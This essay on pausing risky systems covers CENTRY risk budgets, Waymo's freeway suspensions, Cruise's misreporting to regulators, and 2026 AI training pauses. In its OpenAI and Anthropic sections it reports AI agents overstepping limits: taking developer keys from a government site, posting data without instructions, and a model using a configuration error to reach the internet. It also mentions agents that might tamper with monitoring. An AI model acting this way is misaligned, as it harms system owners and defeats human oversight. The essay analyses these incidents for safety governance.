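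Passing a regression test is little evidence that a model will avoid a different failure. Anthropic expects its tests to have other gaps. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sensibly concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Estimating risk while a system runs

AISI accepted a risk for one generation of models and then tested a stronger one under the same decision. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a way to keep the estimate up to date by recalculating it continually while a system runs. They define risk as expected harm:

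R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) is its probability, and L(ω) is the harm it would do. If a test run has a 1% chance of a break-in costing $100,000 and a 10% chance of a nuisance costing $1,000, its risk is $1,000 + $100 = $1,100.

CENTRY divides this risk among the system's data, hardware and model, and gives each a budget. The system is acceptable as long as the total risk does not exceed the total budget. Nobody can observe the risks directly, so CENTRY infers them from the system's behaviour. It predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far events differ from the prediction, and estimates which component best explains the difference. It distinguishes temporary fluctuations from lasting changes. When a component's estimated risk rises, CENTRY adjusts how the system uses that component.

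This would give a risk owner a current figure and some idea of where to look, which a yearly review cannot. But the evidence so far is theoretical. Banerjee and Raju prove results about staying within budget, the delay before detection and the rate of false alarms under stated assumptions, and they work through an illustrative example. The method still requires judgement, because someone has to put a value on each harm and set the budgets.

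Checking only the total risk against the combined budget can hide a component that exceeds its own limit. If data, hardware and the model each have a budget of 3, a system with risks of 1, 1 and 7 would pass because its total is 9, even though the model's risk is more than twice its budget. An operator would do better to enforce each component's budget as well as the total.

The three components also leave out much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026, such as an open network connection and the lack of monitoring. Banerjee and Raju call their division a first approximation and say users can add components for outside tools and human oversight. Running CENTRY on the transcripts of that summer's incidents would be a good test of whether it would have raised the alarm before the agents reached their first real target. A much simpler alarm should work for a test environment that is supposed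 to be sealed, because any connection to the public internet means something is wrong.

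## Waymo's freeway suspensions

A tester can cut a hacking exercise off from the internet, but a robotaxi has to share the road with people who never agreed to take part. Its operator can still choose which roads it uses. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars in about 15 US metro areas, and its cars also used freeways in five of them. In November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

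### The first suspension

Waymo described the first suspension in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for vehicle safety. In April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones six times, five of them on one day. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learned of and responded to closures.

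On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone, or both. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger who said the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes.

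Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. Waymo owns all of them, so it had no customers to notify and could install the new software itself. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished installing it on 29 June.

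The filing describes these changes but gives no test results, such as how often the updated cars still entered closed lanes. It also doesn't specify how low that rate had to be before Waymo would restart.

### The second suspension

Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). In the 9 November incidents, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

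California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November. It cited an incident in which three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another in which a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, so they may or may not be the three that the recall filing dates to 9 November. If they are the same and the filing's date is correct, both incidents leave little doubt that the latest update had not solved the problem.

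The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department had already restricted the company once, after the May incidents, and that the pattern had persisted. Despite the headline, the order, which became public on 17 November, covers only California, and Waymo extended the pause to other states voluntarily.

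Two days later Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update for hand signals on 6 November. On 30 November it still had no fix for the closed lanes, so its driverless cars were staying off freeways. The DMV had given no date for their return.

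### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

During both suspensions, Waymo could cite an excellent safety record. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

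The second number is an estimate, since nobody can observe what human drivers would have done on the same trips. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, describe the company's method in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles. They divided the number of crashes human drivers had in the same cities by the miles those drivers covered, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human crash rate, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. If the 2026 analysis makes the same correction, removing it would still leave Waymo with about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

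An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. The study covered roughly 50 million of Waymo's miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

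The human drivers in such comparisons include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Including them is fair when asking whether robotaxis make a city's roads safer, because they drive on those roads. The comparison is less useful for judging whether a Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive taxi driver.

Waymo has also driven too few miles for even a perfect record to be strong evidence about the rarest and worst crashes. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

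### Why the average does not measure the hazard

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November, so they add nothing to its count of injury crashes. The 82% figure would have been the same if its cars had entered twice as many closed lanes without injuring anyone.

Most of the miles behind the 82% figure also come from ordinary city driving. The human figures in the 2025 paper exclude freeways, and Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. A car that handles junctions very well can still mistake a gap between two cones for an open lane.

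Waymo said in May, according to SFist, that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At 10,000 a day, they would have navigated 400,000 zones in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. There were 11 closed-lane incidents in that period, or about one per 36,000 zones. But most of those zones were presumably on city streets. If the cars met only 1,000 closed freeway lanes, for example, the rate was about one in 90. No one can judge how well the cars handle closed freeway lanes unless Waymo publishes how many they met.

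The average also doesn't show who faces the most risk, as with Britain's gas deaths. Here, the people most at risk are road workers, who stand a few feet from the traffic and benefit little from other people's rides.

Robotaxi errors also come in clusters, unlike those of individual human drivers, because every Waymo runs much the same software. In its July filing, Waymo put the share of recalled cars with the defect at 100%. Waymo's filings list 24 entries or closed-lane incidents between April and November, and 15 of them happened on three days. As a safeguard, Waymo could bar the rest of the fleet from a closed stretch of freeway within seconds of one car entering it, without waiting for a committee to find the cause.

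The 82% figure is still good evidence for letting Waymo operate in cities. But it does not justify leaving a separate fault in place when the company can remove it and keep nearly all of the benefit, just as excellent survival rates would not justify a hospital using an operating theatre with a faulty oxygen supply.

### Whether a pause sends people to worse drivers

The best argument against suspending a robotaxi service is that its passengers will still travel, most of them in cars driven by humans. If human drivers crash more often than robotaxis, a suspension could lead to more injuries than the fault would have caused.

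This argument is very strong when applied to Waymo's whole service. The company's figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.8 for human drivers. If half a million weekly rides averaged five miles each and all moved to human drivers, there would be nearly eight more injury crashes a week. A regulator would need evidence of a serious danger on city streets to justify a suspension of the whole service.

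The argument is much weaker for freeways. Human drivers crash less per mile on freeways than in cities, so Waymo has less room to improve on them. Some passengers will also take a slower Waymo along city streets. Suppose the pause moves 300,000 freeway miles a week to human drivers, who have one more injury crash per million miles than Waymo would. The pause would then cause about one extra injury crash every three weeks.

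The danger on the other side is just as uncertain. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 11 incidents without a collision can only rule out a collision rate above about 24% per incident. At the pace of October and early November, a 24% rate would mean almost one collision every two weeks. The true rate is probably much lower, but because the incidents were clustered, they provide even less evidence than 11 independent ones would.

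So a count of expected crashes is not enough to decide whether Waymo should pause freeway driving. The pause still seems right to me on the available evidence, since a car that hits a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people, and Waymo had already returned to freeways once with a fix that failed. The argument about human drivers is a good reason to keep the pause narrow and end it promptly once the cars are ready.

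### What Cruise did not tell regulators

California's suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, went much further. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. It found the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise's staff had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded later that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it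 had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days after the DMV's order and never restarted the service. General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

The DMV's published reasons for restricting Waymo concern how its cars drove. A regulator can limit a pause to freeways only if it believes the company's account of where the fault lies. Once the DMV decided it could not rely on Cruise's account of a single crash, it had little basis for letting the company keep operating anywhere in the state. Candour is therefore in a company's commercial interest, although Cruise's staff evidently did not think so in the first days after the crash.

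### The four parts of a pause

Any pause, whether it stops a fleet of cars or the training of a model, has a trigger, a scope, someone with the authority to order it, and a condition for restarting. The table compares five pauses.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Who decided | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, April 2026 | Six entries into planned closures in Phoenix | Restrictions on freeway driving | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Better awareness of closures and response to them |
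| Waymo, May 2026 | Seven cars in closed lanes in one day | Freeway rides; city service continued | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Waymo finds and addresses the root causes |
| California's order, November 2026 | Repeated entries into construction zones | Driverless freeway trips and tests in California | DMV | Waymo shows that its correction works |
| Waymo's extension, November 2026 | California's order | Freeway rides in the other states | Waymo | Waymo has published no specific test |
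| Cruise, October 2023 | The dragging, and what the DMV called misrepresentation | All driverless cars in California | DMV | Cruise satisfies the DMV's requirements |

Waymo stopped freeway rides after seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, but eight incidents spread over five weeks in the autumn led only to a software update. Failures are easier to tolerate when they are spread out, even if there are more of them. Waymo could guard against this by deciding in advance when it will suspend freeway rides. Suspending them after three entries into closed lanes in any 30 days, for example, would have stopped rides by 6 November at the latest, before the three entries on 9 November.

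A suspension should cover everywhere the fault could occur. Waymo was right to extend the pause beyond California, because construction zones in Phoenix and Miami can confuse the same software as those in Burlingame. Waymo was also sensible to keep testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, as Potter reports it is doing, because it needs to learn whether a fix works before it removes the driver again.

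It is harder to say who should have the authority to decide when the cars can use freeways. Waymo's committee knew about every incident and could act within a day, but Waymo also decided in June that its cars were ready to return to freeways. In California, the DMV will now review the company's evidence. The DMV has no authority in other states, so Waymo could in principle return to freeways in Phoenix or Austin before satisfying it, although NHTSA would still oversee the recall.

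The weakest part is the condition for restarting. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This is more demanding than NIST's advice to stop until an organisation can manage the risks sufficiently, but the DMV has not published a numerical threshold for "reliably". Installing an update is a poor substitute for such a threshold. Waymo's condition in May covered only causes and remedies, and its cars were driving in closed lanes again by the autumn. NHTSA is also investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal, most of those violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

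A better condition would be based on how many closures the cars encounter. For the DMV to have 95% confidence that Waymo's cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed freeway lanes they encounter, the cars would need to encounter about 3,000 without entering any, with a specialist ready to brake. These encounters should include ramp signs like those in Phoenix, gaps between cones like those in the Bay Area, and police holding back traffic, because 3,000 trips past the same closure would show only that the cars had learned to handle that one.

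## AI companies that delayed training or release in 2026

Waymo suspended a service that passengers were already using, but an AI developer can also pause while training a model or before releasing it. OpenAI did this twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 because of what its agents had done on other organisations' systems, and Anthropic announced several delays on 30 November. Both companies explained why they were stopping but said much less about who would decide to restart and on what evidence.

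### OpenAI's two pauses

If the tasks in reinforcement learning involve software tools, a model can damage someone else's systems before anyone has considered releasing it.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to deploy, while it tightened and tested its research environments. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned run remained on hold, though smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

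The Chinese business outlet Yicai described the new safeguards in more detail. According to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, OpenAI wanted its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. It required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This extra demand would continue after the two-week pause and would be noticeable for a company short of computing power.

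Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the pause would affect later launches. 刘 also reports that some people online asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had finished securing its systems and testing them against attacks. Others wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from a training run that went badly, although OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned.

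The second pause came on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing a review of its agents' behaviour on federal websites. In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) links the pause to a different event in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

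OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again. On 23 October it announced that it had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training.

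The internet ban is more useful than a statement of confidence because it addresses the specific fault that Reuters describes. But OpenAI had already spent part of the summer securing its research environments, and a configuration error still let a model out in September. Similarly, Waymo's June update failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes.

Anthropic responded differently to the summer's incidents. It stopped its cyber tests in July, but Axios reported in August that it was not slowing development broadly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. In November it was moving more than 100 others. Taking people off reinforcement learning probably slows that work, and because the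 first transfers are indefinite, Anthropic has no restart date to meet.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's new measures in an essay, and three of them are pauses.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

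Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models because it found that its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models.

The third measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

Some news reports confused the pretraining delay with the release pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but the six weeks apply to pretraining, and the release pause has no stated end date.

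| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Announced by | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack; evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning for the latest deployment models; largest run held for longer | Sam Altman and OpenAI | Secured and tested research environments |
| OpenAI, September | Agents' actions on government sites; a model's internet access | Training and internal use of the most advanced models | OpenAI | Confidence in additional safeguards |
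| Anthropic, pretraining | A decision that its standards were too low for the next generation | Pretraining of the next model | Dario Amodei | Satisfactory progress by January |
| Anthropic, release | Misuse filters below the required standard | General release of new frontier models | Dario Amodei | Better filters |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | A new model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in capabilities research | Dario Amodei | 14 days pass |

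The least clear part of Anthropic's training delay is who has the authority to end it. Amodei said the company might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". "We" could mean the chief executive, the board or the security team, and these could easily disagree. Anthropic should name the person who will sign the decision to start pretraining.

The restart conditions also lack numbers, except for the 14-day wait, which includes no test. Anthropic could say, for example, what share of disguised requests for help with weapons its filters must catch before it releases another model. Publishing exact security requirements might help thieves, but an outside evaluator could confirm privately that the company had met them.

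Anthropic's new measures are not yet binding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls them voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalise. The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July, before the announcement, so the company could drop the measures without amending the policy.

Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, argued about whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would be spending the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were only a cover, someone would probably blow the whistle. Anthropic could settle much of this dispute by letting its embedded evaluators report how it used its computing power from November to January.

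### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated how much the training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The estimate comes from the project's model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The forecasters modeled a six-week delay to one pretraining run and let the rest of research and development continue. Anthropic's researchers can still run smaller experiments, improve training methods and use the models they already have.

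A much cruder calculation than the project's shows how a six-week delay can set research back by far less than six weeks. Suppose the next model would make research 5% faster than the current one does. If it arrives 42 days late, researchers lose 5% of 42 days' work, or about two days. They would lose far more if the new model were a much bigger improvement, or if they had to stop work while they waited for it.

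A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect because the company loses time repeatedly. The table shows the project's median estimates for the 14-day wait and for the longer one that Amodei wants in law. These estimates assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

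| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate that the short wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The estimated delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two".

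These figures depend on a forecast that has recently changed a lot. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters expected AI to automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Before this update, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters moved their dates earlier because of METR's rough estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. "Two to three days" is therefore best read as "very little" rather than as a measurement.

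The forecast also measures only speed, not safety. Anthropic said it delayed the run mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment. If that work prevents a theft of the next model, the delay will have been well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they would have without it. That depends on what Anthropic's staff get done by January, which the forecasters did not try to model.

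### Limited release

A company that is unsure about a model can release it to a few users instead of withholding it from everyone. Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners.

Releasing a model only to selected partners reduces exposure and has benefits that withholding it entirely does not. A developer can check the identity of 50 partners and follow up anything strange they report, which it could not do with millions of customers. If the model is good at finding security flaws, the partners can also use it to repair their own systems before criminals get anything similar.

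Vetting partners works best against misuse by customers. It does less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions, because even a trustworthy partner may give the model access to important systems. Vetting would not have prevented the severely harmful actions Mythos 5.1 took in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise.

A company that limits a release also needs a condition for widening access. Otherwise it can add partners in steps that each seem small and reach general release without deciding to. Before each expansion, Anthropic could set a maximum number of users and review the incidents so far.

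### Who should slow down, and who should decide

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate halt, and it addresses the problem that no company or country can rely on a slowdown unless it can check that others are slowing too.

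Amodei wants a slowdown but opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

His November proposals would make the waiting period a legal requirement. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The government could also block a model's training, release or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The bills in Congress would grant some similar powers. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers blocking unsafe training to limiting the computing power companies use for research, because blocking unsafe training rewards companies for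 making their models safer.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) argues for the limit. It proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift most of that power away from capabilities research. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. An auditor can count computing power more easily than a regulator can judge whether a model is aligned. But a cap treats careful and reckless companies alike, so Amodei's point about incentives is a good one. The two policies could work together, with the cap limiting overall speed and the safety requirement determining which models may go ahead.

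Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, often by imposing rules that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot. The concern is reasonable when a leading company proposes rules for its own industry. Outside testing and resident evaluators would cost a small developer proportionally more than they would cost Anthropic.

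But some of the plan doesn't fit the charge well. The waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly hold back whichever company is ahead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not shield companies from liability. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. Congress can best address the remaining worry by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

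Trump objected for a different reason, telling reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and would stay there. Lifland, by contrast, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

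Similar reasoning applies between companies. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a lead. If a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the world may be worse off. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post describes a developer that expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone would seem to make a good outcome less likely.

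Those numbers are a strong argument against stopping for good, but not against a short, useful delay. If the developer has a 50% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If a six-week delay cuts its chance of being first to 45%, the overall chance falls to 69%. The delay is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome when this developer is first from 80% to a little over 82%. The developer's chance of being first falls less if rivals are pausing too, and OpenAI had stopped its most advanced training for about four weeks that autumn.

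The argument also depends on the developer being right that it is safer than its rival. The rival's staff could do the same calculation with the 80% and the 60% swapped, and then neither company would slow down. This is a good reason for a government to set the pace of development for all of them. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay, though other news may have contributed.

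### Internal use before release

A company's own staff use its models before customers do, and some models, such as Anthropic's "Model 2", are not meant for customers at all. A developer that assessed risk only at release would never assess a model like Model 2.

Companies need to decide on internal use separately from release because the risks are different. At release, the main worry is often that outsiders will misuse the model, so filters matter a great deal. Few users inside the company are malicious, but an agent may be able to reach training code, model weights or the systems that monitor it. Anthropic has paused release until its misuse filters improve, but better filters would do little to stop an agent from tampering with the company's own monitoring.

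OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to treat internal use separately. OpenAI's autumn pause covered internal use, and it now has alignment tests that can block wider use within the company. Anthropic reviews a model before staff start using it. Amodei says Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while continuing testing and strengthening monitoring and controls.

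The 14-day wait covers only research that would make future models more capable, so staff could presumably use the new model for other work from the first day, including writing the company's ordinary software. The law Amodei proposes would go further by requiring a risk assessment every time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

Staff learn what a model is like partly by using it, so a decision made before any use would rest on little evidence. The company can deal with this by widening access in steps. Testers could use the model first in a sealed environment, then a small group under close monitoring, then the rest of the staff. Capabilities research would come last, because mistakes there could carry over into later models. The person who approves each step should not be running the research that the model would speed up.

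Fourteen days is short for such a process. METR's autumn review of the research speed-up at Anthropic took 11 weeks. That review addressed a broader question than whether one model is safe to use, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would give an outside evaluator time for a similar review before the model started to help build its successor.
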